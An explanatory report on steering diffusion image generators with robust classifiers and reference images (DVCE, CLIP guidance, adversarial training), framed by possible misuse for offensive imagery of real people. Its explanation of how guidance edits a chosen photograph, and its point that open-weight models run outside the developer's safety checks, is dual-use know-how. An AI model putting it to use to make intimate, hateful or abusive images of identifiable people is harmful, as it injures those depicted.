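# Image generators guided by robust classifiers and reference images: misuse for offensive content, safeguards and detection

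## What does it mean to steer an image generator?

An image generator is a machine learning model that produces new pictures. Steering it means influencing which picture it produces, usually by supplying a description, a category label or another picture. Many of the best-known generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Because this happens gradually, anyone with enough access to the model can push the picture in a chosen direction at each step. In one line of research, a classifier, which is a model that recognises what an image shows, provides the direction, while a second adjustment keeps the result close to a given photograph. Researchers developed this combination largely to find out what classifiers have learned, but it could also help someone make offensive pictures, including pictures of real people.

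### Adding noise and taking it away

Take a photograph of a lynx. To a computer it is a grid of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, added random noise to training photographs in 1,000 small steps, until practically nothing of the original remained. Theirs was the first demonstration that diffusion models could produce high-quality pictures. Nobody has to run through the steps one by one, since a single formula gives the noisy picture at any step t:

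x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the lynx photograph, ε is a grid of random numbers of the same size, and α_t is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises. Under Ho and colleagues' schedule, the photograph and the noise have about equal weights after 250 steps (0.72 and 0.69). After 500 steps the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and by the end the photograph's weight is below 0.01.

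Training teaches a neural network to undo this. The network receives the noisy lynx and the step number, and predicts ε, the noise. The training program compares the prediction with the noise it actually added, then adjusts the network's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to shrink the squared error. It repeats this many times, with a random photograph and a random step each time. Ho and colleagues also tried having the network predict the clean photograph directly, but the pictures came out worse. Given x_t and the predicted ε, one can still solve the formula for x_0, which gives a rough estimate of the finished picture at every step, and some steering methods depend on that estimate.

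To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the program removes part of it and, except at the last step, mixes in a little fresh noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as running from coarse to fine, so an animal's outline would appear well before its whiskers. Newer generators need far fewer than 1,000 steps. In the speed tests in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the German company Black Forest Labs' announcement of a small generator, the standard version used 50 steps and a faster one used 16.

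The process described so far doesn't let users request a particular subject, such as a lynx. A model that Ho and colleagues trained on photographs of churches produced churches, but users couldn't choose which ones. Much of the control over an image is added during generation. In *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance*, Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues (2026) define guidance as control at that stage, through a correction added to the denoising steps, without retraining the network. A derivation in *Generative Models* (2026) confirms that guidance leaves the noising half of the procedure unchanged.

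### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns an image a probability for each of several labels. Many classifiers in this research were trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels such as "hen" or "baseball". For the lynx photograph, a good classifier gives most of the probability to "lynx" and a little to other cats.

The gradient is the direction in which small changes to an image raise a given score fastest. For the label "cheetah", it shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel of the lynx photograph would make "cheetah" more probable, and how strongly. Computing it requires access to the classifier's internals, because the calculation runs backwards through all its layers.

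After a few small steps along this gradient, an ordinary classifier usually labels the picture a cheetah with high confidence, while a person still sees the same lynx, perhaps with faint static over it. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) describes a standard way to produce one, projected gradient descent, in which an attacker repeatedly changes the picture along the gradient to make the classifier's error as large as possible. The method is called "projected" because it limits the total change by pulling the picture back whenever it strays too far from the original.

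Adversarial training is the usual defence. Before each round of learning, the training program attacks the photographs in this way, then teaches the classifier to label the altered lynx correctly. This produces a robust classifier, which tiny changes do not fool. The gradients of a robust classifier also tend to show features that a person would recognise as belonging to the label, such as something like spots for a cheetah, and Kawar and colleagues make use of this side effect.

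### Ways to control a generator, and the access they need

Text prompts are the most familiar form of control. The developer trains the network on pictures paired with descriptions, so the network learns to use a description as an input along with the noisy picture and the step number. A request for a lynx in snow then affects every prediction the network makes. The user needs only a website or an API, which lets a program send requests to a company's model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools.

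Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol proposed in 2021, uses a classifier to steer the denoising. At each step, the program computes the classifier's gradient for the wanted label and adds a multiple of it to the generator's own step, without changing the generator's weights. Ordinary classifiers learn from clean photographs, but most denoising steps involve pictures closer to static, so the original method needs a classifier trained on noisy pictures at every noise level. Lai and colleagues count this among the method's main drawbacks and add that such classifiers can struggle with the noisiest pictures. Later methods, which *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises, use off-the-shelf classifiers instead. Some of them apply the classifier to the running estimate of the finished picture, although Razafindralambo and colleagues point out that this estimate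 is inaccurate in the early steps.

Whichever classifier the user picks, the program has to intervene between steps. A hosted service runs the model on the company's own computers and normally returns only the finished picture, so in practice classifier guidance requires access to the generator's weights. It has remained more a research tool than a product feature.

Ho and Salimans later developed classifier-free guidance, which steers the generator without a classifier. During training, the developer blanks out the label or description at random, typically for one picture in ten, so that a single network learns to denoise both with and without it. During generation, the program takes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with a blank, and exaggerates the difference between them. Exaggerating it more makes the pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less. Stable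 Diffusion, an open-weight generator from 2022, worked this way. It is hard to tell from outside which of today's hosted products do, because the developer chooses the method and customers may never see a setting for it.

Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model. The user continues the training on chosen pictures, say a few dozen photographs of one particular cat, until the generator reliably produces that cat. A variant called LoRA needs less computing power because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Black Forest Labs released a version of Klein specifically for fine-tuning, with LoRA support at release. According to its *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), it also offers companies a licence to the weights of its larger hosted model so that they can fine-tune it on their own data. Ideogram, another image-generation company, lists custom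 models among its products. OpenAI seems to be stricter. TrustList's software directory entry *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model page marks fine-tuning as not supported.

Most current products also accept one or more reference images, which are pictures that the generated image is made to resemble, together with a prompt. Klein takes up to ten and Ideogram 4.6 up to five. Some products also accept a mask, which confines the change to a marked region. Black Forest Labs demonstrates this with rows of pale blue auditorium seats, only one of which turns bright yellow. Such edits take little effort. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, Willison (2026) sent OpenAI's model a line chart and, in a single typed command, asked for a raccoon scientist studying it thoughtfully. The model returned the chart with a cartoon raccoon in a lab coat in front of it.

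Someone who has the model's weights can also steer it with a reference image, by using the gradient of a similarity score in the denoising steps just as they would use a classifier's gradient. Lai and colleagues mention similarity to a reference image as a possible steering signal.

| Method | What the user supplies | Are the generator's weights necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | A description | No |
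| Classifier guidance | A label, and a classifier whose gradients the user can compute | Yes |
| Classifier-free guidance | A prompt or label, for a model whose developer trained it this way | No, though a user who holds them can set the strength |
| Fine-tuning | Example pictures and computing time | Yes, unless the company offers it as a service |
| Picture to edit | A picture, usually with a prompt and sometimes a mask | No, unless the picture steers through a gradient |

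Access to the weights matters for safety as well as for control. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes checks on the prompt, any uploaded picture and the finished image. These checks work because every request passes through the company's systems. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so the user decides whether any check runs. Hardware is not a major obstacle either. Klein has 5.6 billion parameters, and Black Forest Labs reports that a compressed version runs on consumer graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. On an RTX 4070, a gaming card, the faster version makes a picture in under nine seconds.

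### What "offensive content" covers

Offensive content here falls into four categories. Hateful imagery attacks or degrades people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. Gore shows graphic injury or death. Intimate image abuse means making or sharing sexual or intimate images of a real, identifiable person, including synthetic images, without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material shows the sexual abuse or sexualisation of children. "Offensive" understates the last two, which can seriously harm the person shown whether or not any viewer takes offence.

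Companies categorize harmful content somewhat differently. OpenAI tests its image models on separate categories for sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, abuse and several more. It puts fabricated or compromising depictions of real people in a residual category, next to religious satire. Yet it also describes such depictions as a new challenge, because the added realism of Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes (fabricated images of real people, places or events).

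Much offensive imagery is legal. Many commercial services ban gore, but adults in many countries may legally make it. Laws on hateful imagery vary widely between countries. Germany punishes the public display of Nazi symbols, with exceptions that include art and teaching, while the United States constitution protects most such displays. Intimate image abuse is a crime in a growing number of countries, though some punish only sharing a synthetic image, while others also punish making one. Most countries outlaw making, possessing or sharing child sexual abuse material, and their laws differ mainly on images in which no real child appears. These laws can also apply to researchers who want to test a generator.

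A sexual image of a consenting adult can look exactly like one that amounts to intimate image abuse, because the difference lies in who the person is and whether they agreed. A safety classifier, which labels images as safe or unsafe, works from the image alone unless someone supplies other information. Gore is easier to identify from the image, since most of what makes a picture gory is visible.

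### A label and a reference image together

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) combines classifier guidance with a reference image. In one example, the reference image is a photograph of a lynx. The classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards "cheetah", while a penalty on the distance from the photograph limits other changes. The result keeps the photograph's overall structure but shows a cheetah, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 99 per cent. Such a picture is a visual counterfactual, a realistic, slightly changed version of an image that receives a different label from the original. It is useful because the changes show which features the classifier relies on.

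The method of Augustin and colleagues runs on the user's own machine, with whatever photograph and classifier the user chooses, and no company sees the request. Otherwise, it seems similar to what any customer of a hosted product can do with an uploaded photograph and a written instruction. The questions are whether steering a generator with a label and a reference image together gives an abuser anything that a prompt and an uploaded photograph do not, and who could prevent or notice the abuse.

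## Why does a robust classifier steer better than an ordinary one?

A classifier can label photographs very accurately and still have gradients that look like random noise. This is a problem for classifier guidance, which uses only the classifier's gradients. Adversarial training produces gradients that people can interpret, and in 2022 Kawar and colleagues found that it also makes the generated pictures slightly better. Later work has obtained usable gradients in other ways.

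### From Bayes' rule to a denoising step

Let x be a picture and y a label such as "cheetah". Write p(x) for the probability of the picture among everything the generator might produce, and p(x given y) for its probability among cheetah pictures only. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x given y) = p(x) · p(y given x) / p(y)

A classifier estimates p(y given x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Taking the gradient with respect to the picture (written ∇) then removes p(y), which is the same for every picture:

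∇ log p(x given y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y given x)

The generator supplies the first term on the right. Its noise prediction, multiplied by −1/√(1 − α_t), estimates ∇ log p(x_t), because removing noise moves a picture towards more probable ones. The classifier supplies the second term. Adding the two terms steers the generator towards cheetahs even if it was trained without labels.

The same rule applies to the noisy picture x_t at each step. *Don't be so negative! Score-based Generative Modeling with Oracle-assisted Guidance* (2023) expresses the correct label probability as the average of the label probabilities for all the clean pictures that could lie behind the noisy one, weighted by how likely each picture is. A very noisy picture of a lynx could also be a cheetah or a patterned cushion, so a good classifier spreads its probability over many labels at that stage.

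Each denoising step draws the next picture from a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance Σ. Close to μ, the logarithm of the label's probability is roughly a straight slope, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight slope moves its centre without changing its width. The new mean, in the notation of Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, is

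μ′ = μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y given x_t)

where s is a number called the guidance scale. As an invented example, take one pixel with a mean brightness of 0.40, a variance of 0.01 and a gradient of 3. A scale of 1 moves the mean to 0.43, and a scale of 2 moves it to 0.46. The variance is larger in the early, noisy steps, so the same gradient moves the picture further there than near the end.

### What the guidance scale does

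Using a guidance scale of s amounts to raising p(y given x) to the power s, so a scale of 1 follows Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose a classifier gives one picture a 0.9 probability of being a cheetah and another 0.6. Guidance favours the first by a factor of 1.5 at a scale of 1 and by a factor of about 5 at a scale of 4. At higher scales, the output therefore concentrates on obvious cheetahs with their spots in full view, and cheetahs half hidden in grass become rare.

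Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) write in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* that practitioners usually choose a guidance scale above 1 because they want convincing pictures more than a representative sample of, say, all cheetahs. Kawar and colleagues cite a proof that scales other than 1 do not generally correspond to a valid probability distribution, so practitioners choose the scale by trial and error.

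Precision measures fidelity as the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones closely enough to fall among them. Recall measures diversity as the share of real pictures that fall among the generated ones. With an ordinary classifier on ImageNet, Kawar and colleagues found that raising the scale from 0 to 4 increased precision from 0.70 to 0.86 but reduced recall from 0.65 to 0.37.

### High accuracy, meaningless gradients

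Ordinary training rewards a classifier for giving the right label a high probability on each training picture. It does not account for how that probability changes when the picture changes slightly, but guidance depends entirely on this slope.

A classifier can be accurate on real photographs even if its gradient looks like static to a person. Suppose its score for "cheetah" depends very slightly on each of the 49,152 numbers in a 128 by 128 colour picture, with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. The gradient is this pattern of weights. Random static that changes every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, shifts the score by only around 0.01, because the positive and negative effects mostly cancel. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by nearly 2, which multiplies the odds of "cheetah" by about seven. The classifier can still be accurate on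 real photographs because the pixels in them practically never line up with the weights in this way.

Kawar and colleagues repeat a more general argument by Srinivas and Fleuret, who added the same arbitrary function of the picture to a classifier's raw score for every label. This leaves the predictions and the training loss unchanged, but the gradients of the raw scores can become anything. The argument has a gap when applied to guidance, because guidance uses the gradient of log p(y given x). That gradient depends only on the differences between raw scores, so the added function cancels there too.

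Sahu and colleagues showed that a classifier's probabilities can become almost perfect while its gradient stays as wrong as before. They multiplied the true probability of a label by 1 + δ · sin(n · x_1), which adds a ripple of height δ and frequency n along one coordinate of the picture. The ripple's slope is roughly its height times its frequency, so if the height shrinks as 1/n, the slope does not shrink as n grows. In a simulation with two labels and 50 coordinates, they raised n from 10 to 1,000. The classifier's error (its average divergence from the true probabilities) fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. When the ripple's height shrank more slowly, as 1/√n, the classifier's error fell tenfold and the gradient error rose from about 4 to 300.

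They also proved that if the classifier is smooth enough, meaning that its slope and curvature stay within certain bounds, a small classification error does guarantee a small gradient error. Cutting the classification error by a factor of 100 cuts the bound on the squared gradient error by a factor of only about 10, and they proved that no better rate is possible. They acknowledge that one of their conditions may fail for typical deep networks.

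Sahu and colleagues used handwritten digits for their test on real data. They trained two classifiers that differed only in their activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to its intermediate results. One classifier's curves were smooth and the other's had corners. Their accuracies were nearly the same, at 86.7 and 86.1 per cent, but the smooth one steered better, in that a third, independent classifier recognised more of the generated digits as the ones requested. Neither classifier had adversarial training, so the experiment supports the benefit of smoothness in general but did not directly test robustness.

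### What adversarial training changes

An attacker who can change a picture by a small distance r can raise the classifier's loss by roughly r times the length of the gradient. Unlike ordinary training, training on attacked pictures therefore penalises steep gradients. The classifier in the example can no longer rely on its 49,152 tiny weights, because an attacker can exploit them all at once with a change that nobody would notice. It does better by relying on features that take a large change to fake, such as a cheetah's spots or the tufts on a lynx's ears.

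In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues described recognisable features in the gradients of robust classifiers. Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned. Kawar and colleagues compared a robust classifier with an ordinary one by changing photographs along each one's gradient, without a generator. The robust classifier produced pictures that looked more like the target label and had less static.

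The theory doesn't fully explain why this works, so the case for robust classifiers as guides rests mainly on experiments. For example, adversarial training would not remove the ripple that Sahu and colleagues constructed, because the ripple's height is tiny and an attacker can gain no more than that height from it.

There was also reason to expect a modest result. Kaur and colleagues found in 2019 that training on pictures with random noise makes gradients somewhat more readable, though less so than adversarial training. Any classifier for the original form of guidance is trained on noisy pictures, so the "ordinary" classifier in these comparisons should already have part of the benefit.

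### The 2022 test on ImageNet

Kawar and colleagues took the classifier design that Dhariwal and Nichol had used for guidance and trained it from scratch on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. They used the usual adversarial training, except that they first added noise to each image, at the level of a randomly chosen diffusion step, and stopped each attack as soon as it fooled the classifier. Without the early stop, heavy noise and a full attack together could overwhelm the classifier early in training.

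Kawar and colleagues used Dhariwal and Nichol's already trained generator, which took the label as an input, so even the "unguided" pictures in the comparison were generated using the label. They generated 50,000 pictures with each method, 50 for every label, and used the scale that worked best for each classifier, which was 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one. Their main measure was FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures as represented by a standard image-recognition network. A lower FID is better.

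| Measure | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision (fidelity) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall (diversity) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The ordinary classifier accounts for about 96 per cent of the total improvement in FID. Making it robust lowered FID by another 0.12. Recall fell, partly because the robust classifier ran at a higher scale. When both ran at a scale of 1, the robust classifier had higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53), so it seems to offer a slightly better trade-off between fidelity and diversity.

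On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, the difference almost disappears. The best FID was 7.58 with the robust classifier, 7.62 with the ordinary one and 7.67 with no guidance. Kawar and colleagues also varied the type and strength of the attack used in training. The resulting robust classifiers scored between 7.60 and 7.67 at a guidance scale where the ordinary one scored 7.65, so a poor choice of attack could cancel the benefit.

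FID depends on an image-recognition network, and following an ordinary classifier's gradient resembles an attack on such networks, so the ordinary method's score could be better than its pictures deserve. That makes the opinion survey more informative. Kawar and colleagues showed people 200 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same label and starting noise, and asked which picture was more realistic and closer to the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4 per cent favoured the robust version, 32.4 per cent favoured the ordinary one, and the rest reported no difference. When people chose a side, they picked the robust version about 55 per cent of the time. The preference was statistically significant, but a viewer shown a single pair could easily prefer the ordinary version. In a handful of cases the ordinary classifier gave the better picture, mostly because of lighting, saturation or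 focus.

The gain is small even though the gradients look very different, probably because the generator removes much of the noise in an ordinary classifier's gradient before it reaches the finished picture. At every step, the generator's own term in the sum pulls the picture back towards realistic photographs, and a denoiser is good at removing static.

### From fixed labels to free text

A classifier trained on ImageNet can steer a generator only towards its 1,000 labels. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, removes that limit. Its image encoder and text encoder turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and it was trained on 400 million picture-caption pairs to make the lists for matching pictures and captions similar. Anyone can therefore type a phrase and use CLIP's gradients to compute which changes to a picture would make it match the phrase better. But these gradients are as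 unreadable as an ordinary classifier's.

In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) applied adversarial training to CLIP. They kept the text encoder fixed, attacked each image to weaken its match with its caption, and trained the image encoder to restore the match. The attacks were very weak, equivalent to an average change of about 1/255 per pixel value. They kept the attacks weak because they wanted readable gradients more than resistance to attack, and because stronger training might have damaged what CLIP had already learned. The resulting model has perceptually aligned gradients for arbitrary text.

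A test of robust CLIP used CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts a set of curves until CLIP scores the drawing as a good match for a prompt. An independent model then chose which of 100 prompts each drawing was made from. It chose correctly for 1 per cent of the drawings made with ordinary CLIP and 32 per cent of those made with the robust version. These drawings were made without CLIPDraw's usual safeguard against bad gradients, which is to give CLIP many randomly altered copies of the drawing at once. With the safeguard, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent, though a second independent model still found a clear difference, at 31 against 52 per cent. As on ImageNet, robustness helped most when nothing else kept the picture sensible.

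In a follow-up, *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2024) added a second training goal. The model makes pictures from random noise by following its own gradients, then learns to give those pictures low scores and real photographs high ones. On captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, it reached an FID of 26.7 with no separate generator. The earlier robust CLIP, with the same architecture, scored 47.6 with the altered copies and 82.0 without them. Dedicated generators still did much better, with the best in the comparison scoring 9.1.

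Ganz and Elad used the energy-based model to steer diffusion models that had learned to generate ImageNet pictures without labels or text. At each of 25 steps, the program moved the running estimate of the finished picture along the gradient for a typed phrase. This turned an unconditional generator into one that follows text. They show example pictures but don't measure how often the method works or how it compares with ordinary CLIP in the same role.

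### Making do with an ordinary classifier

Vaeth and colleagues tried to steer with classifiers trained only on clean pictures. They call a classifier "robust" if it was trained on the random noise of the diffusion process. Their robust classifier had no adversarial training, so it would count as ordinary in Kawar and colleagues' terms.

In tests on small portrait photographs, a classifier trained only on clean pictures did no better than guessing before a quarter of the noising steps were complete. Its gradient also changed sharply from one step to the next, even when the two noisy pictures were nearly the same. Using this gradient directly for guidance pushed the pictures so far off course that the generator could not recover.

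Two changes fixed this. The program applies the classifier to the running estimate of the finished picture, as some earlier methods do, and then averages the gradients over time:

v_t = 0.99 · v_previous + 0.01 · g_t

Here g_t is the gradient at the current step and v_t is the direction the program uses. Each new gradient has a weight of only one hundredth, so a direction must persist over many steps to have much effect, and erratic changes largely cancel out. Because the average starts from zero, the guidance is also weak in the earliest steps, where the gradients are least reliable.

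One test used synthetic pictures of three kinds of sports ball on a white background, with baseballs as the target. Without guidance, the classifier recognised 29.6 per cent of the generated pictures as baseballs, close to the third expected by chance. With stabilised guidance, it recognised 91.1 per cent. That figure alone could be misleading, because the same classifier guided the generation and scored the results, but the FID measured against baseball pictures from the collection also improved, from 155.2 to 18.5. On the portraits, the stabilised classifier even did slightly better than the one trained on noise.

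The method takes far more memory because the gradient has to run back through the generator as well as the classifier, and its results still depend heavily on the guidance scale. Vaeth and colleagues also tried only one small classifier design.

### Is robustness still necessary?

Steering seems to require a gradient that is reasonably smooth and keeps a consistent direction. Adversarial training is one of several ways to get such a gradient, so it is probably not necessary for steering as such. Noise in training, smooth activation functions and averaging over steps all help too. A direct comparison between an adversarially trained classifier and Vaeth and colleagues' stabilised one, on the same generator, would settle more than any of the existing experiments, but neither team ran one.

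A result from November 2026 suggests that adversarial training can still be useful. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) studied flow models, close relatives of diffusion models that move from noise to picture along a smooth path. They trained a classifier to distinguish points on the generator's own path from points on a path traced backwards from real photographs, and used its gradient to nudge pictures from the first path towards the second. Without adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and extra correction steps no longer helped consistently. With it, the method improved FID on CIFAR-10 from 4.34 to 3.47, though a corrector that was not a classifier did slightly better, at 3.37. The classifier judges whether a half-finished picture is on the right path, not what it shows, so the result applies to labels such as "cheetah" only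 by analogy.

Robust classifiers are improving, partly thanks to diffusion models. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained classifiers with the added help of a diffusion model's synthetic images and internal representations. These classifiers withstood attacks better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The study measured resistance to attack, so it is still an open question whether such classifiers would also steer better.

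A generator can follow a text prompt without a classifier, but a classifier can add something the generator's training left out. Kawar and colleagues point out that a user can add new labels without retraining the generator, or combine several by adding their gradients. A classifier is also necessary when researchers are studying the classifier itself. If they want to know what a particular ordinary classifier has learned, they cannot replace it with a robust one, which may have learned something else. Augustin and colleagues therefore kept the ordinary classifier and used a robust one only to restrict the ordinary classifier's gradient.

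## What does a reference image add?

Classifier guidance alone produces an arbitrary cheetah. To turn a particular photograph of a lynx into a cheetah with the same pose and background, the program also needs a measure of how much the generated picture differs from the photograph. It then has to balance three partly conflicting aims: matching the label, resembling the reference image and looking real.

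### The combined objective

Write r for the reference image and D(x, r) for the distance between it and a generated picture x. The program favours pictures with a high value of

log p(x) + s · log p(y given x) − d · D(x, r)

As in classifier guidance, the first term is the generator's score for realism, and the second is the classifier's score for the label y multiplied by the guidance scale s. The distance term lowers the total as the picture moves away from the reference, and d sets the strength of this penalty. At each denoising step, the program adds the distance term's gradient along with the classifier's.

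A half-finished picture is full of noise, so comparing it directly with a clean reference image would mostly measure the noise. Augustin and colleagues therefore compare the reference image with the running estimate of the finished picture. Liu, Park and colleagues instead add noise to the reference image until it matches the noise level of the current step (*More Control for Free! Image Synthesis with Semantic Diffusion Guidance*, 2021).

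Augustin and colleagues also start from a partly noised copy of the photograph instead of pure noise, so the generated image has much of the photograph's layout from the start. They found it hard to make small but meaningful changes with the distance penalty alone. They rescale the classifier's gradient and the distance gradient to a standard length before weighting them, which let them use the same weights for every photograph and classifier.

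### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a picture were a single number x. The generator's pictures follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so its log density is −x²/2 plus a constant. The classifier adds 2x, which favours larger numbers. The reference image is at −1, and its penalty is (d/2)(x + 1)². The sum is

−x²/2 + 2x − (d/2)(x + 1)²

Collecting the terms in x² and x gives another bell curve, with mean (2 − d)/(1 + d) and variance 1/(1 + d). For the last column of the table, we assume that the classifier's label changes from "lynx" to "cheetah" at x = 0.

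| Strength of the reference, d | Mean | Standard deviation | Share of pictures labelled "cheetah" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 76% |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 9 | −0.7 | 0.32 | 1% |

The mean is a weighted average of 2, where guidance alone would take the picture, and −1, where the reference is, with weights 1 and d. A stronger reference therefore brings the picture closer to the photograph but makes the new label less likely. Once d exceeds 2, the average picture is still a lynx. A stronger reference also makes the results less varied.

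A user could get the cheetah back by strengthening the classifier as well. With d at 9, the classifier would have to add 14x instead of 2x to return the mean to 0.5. The generator's preference for values near 0 would then have little effect, because the classifier and reference terms would be much stronger. With actual images, high settings for both terms can likewise produce something that matches the label and resembles the photograph but doesn't look real.

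The example exaggerates the conflict in one respect. On a line, every step towards the label beyond −1 moves away from the reference. A real picture has many thousands of numbers, so the program can change the cat without changing the rock behind it. How far that change moves the picture from the reference depends on how the program measures distance.

### Distance in pixels and in learned features

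The simplest measure adds up the absolute differences between corresponding pixel values. Augustin and colleagues chose it because it tends to concentrate the changes in a few places. Squaring the differences would penalize one large change more than many small ones with the same total.

Pixel distance can be a poor measure of how different two pictures look. If a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes as much as it can, yet the picture looks the same. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) note in *DiG-IN* that the appropriate amount of change also depends on the size of the object, so a penalty that suits a distant lynx is too strict for one that fills the frame. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) add in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* that unimportant fine detail can dominate the total distance.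 Their generator works on a compressed version of the picture, and expanding it again alters fine texture even where nothing of interest has changed.

The alternative is to pass both pictures through a neural network and compare its internal results, or features. Liu and colleagues used CLIP for this, after training its image encoder to give noisy pictures the same features as clean ones. They tried several comparisons, each preserving something different:

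- Comparing one overall list of features keeps the general subject but lets the pose and layout vary.
- Comparing features location by location also keeps the pose and layout.
- Comparing how often features occur together, regardless of location, keeps the style. This let a generator trained on bedroom photographs produce bedrooms in the style of a painting.

Semantic Diffusion Guidance, a method from Liu and colleagues, can combine a reference image with a typed description by adding the similarity scores for the two, each with its own weight. One example keeps the general look of a bedroom but adds windows, and another keeps a person's general appearance but adds sunglasses. Liu and colleagues measured text and image guidance separately, but they show only example pictures for the combination.

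The test of image guidance used CLIP to pick out the picture made from a reference photograph among 99 unrelated ones. On portraits, CLIP chose correctly 52 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for ILVR, an earlier method that copies the layout of the reference. The new method's pictures also varied more. But CLIP helped make the pictures it judged, so the 52 per cent probably overstates the method's performance. As the one-dimensional example would suggest, doubling the guidance scale for cats raised the share of correct choices from 18 to 28 per cent and lowered the diversity score from 0.617 to 0.565.

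A learned distance misses any difference that its network does not detect. The better measure depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to change one thing in a photograph needs a measure that accounts for where things are in the image, while someone who wants a new picture of a similar cat does not.

### What visual counterfactuals are for

Augustin and colleagues developed DVCE (2022) to investigate image classifiers. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) explains why a visual counterfactual has to be realistic. An earlier definition required only the closest picture with a different label, so an adversarial example would meet it.

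Good counterfactuals can show what a classifier has wrongly learned to associate with a label. When Augustin and colleagues changed pictures towards "tench", a kind of fish, human hands and faces appeared, because many of the training photographs show an angler holding the fish. Pictures changed towards "bee" gained flowers but no bee. For "tiger cat", the method produced tiger faces, which led the researchers to find tigers among the training photographs for that label. Such pictures could show a developer that the training data need correcting, even if the classifier's accuracy looks good.

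### Cone projection

DVCE hardly changed the photograph when it used only an ordinary classifier's gradient, so Augustin and colleagues used a robust classifier to restrict that gradient.

The program only allows steps within a cone of directions around the ordinary classifier's gradient. If the robust classifier's gradient points outside the cone, the program replaces it with the nearest direction inside. The cone's edge is less than a right angle from the ordinary gradient, so a small enough step in the new direction still raises the ordinary classifier's score. The robust gradient contributes recognisable features such as spots. With a wider cone, these features are clearer, but the steps follow the ordinary classifier less closely.

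Farid and colleagues doubt that the result still explains the ordinary classifier. They measured the angle between the two gradients while making counterfactuals from 100 photographs. It exceeded 60 degrees about 98 per cent of the time, so the projection was almost always active. In their examples, removing the ordinary classifier barely changed the pictures. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection, that the supporting classifier can hide what the one under study contributes.

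Augustin and colleagues had found that switching robust classifiers changed the pictures no more than changing the random start did. Both findings would make sense if robust classifiers have similar gradients and the generator removes most of the ordinary classifier's contribution as noise. In that case, DVCE with cone projection mostly shows what robust classifiers in general associate with a cheetah. This is a serious weakness in an explanation but hardly matters to someone who only wants the picture.

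### How DVCE compared with its rivals

The main comparison in the 2022 study avoids this problem because it uses a robust classifier throughout, without cone projection. It compares the study's method with two other methods, SVCE and Blended Diffusion. SVCE has no generator and changes the photograph directly along the robust classifier's gradient, staying within a fixed distance of the original. Blended Diffusion is an editing method that Augustin and colleagues adapted by applying its distance penalty to the whole picture.

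They measured realism with FID, but unchanged photographs can get a good FID just because they are real. To prevent this, they divided the ImageNet labels into two groups, altered pictures from each group to match labels from the other, and compared the results with real photographs of the new labels. Unaltered photographs scored 41.5 on this test.

They also asked 20 researchers in machine learning or related fields to judge 44 sets of pictures. For each picture, participants could say that it showed meaningful features of the new label, that it looked realistic, or that the changes were subtle but understandable. They could choose several of these or none.

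| Measure | DVCE | SVCE | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence in the new label | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |
| FID (lower is better) | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Meaningful changes | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Subtle changes | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

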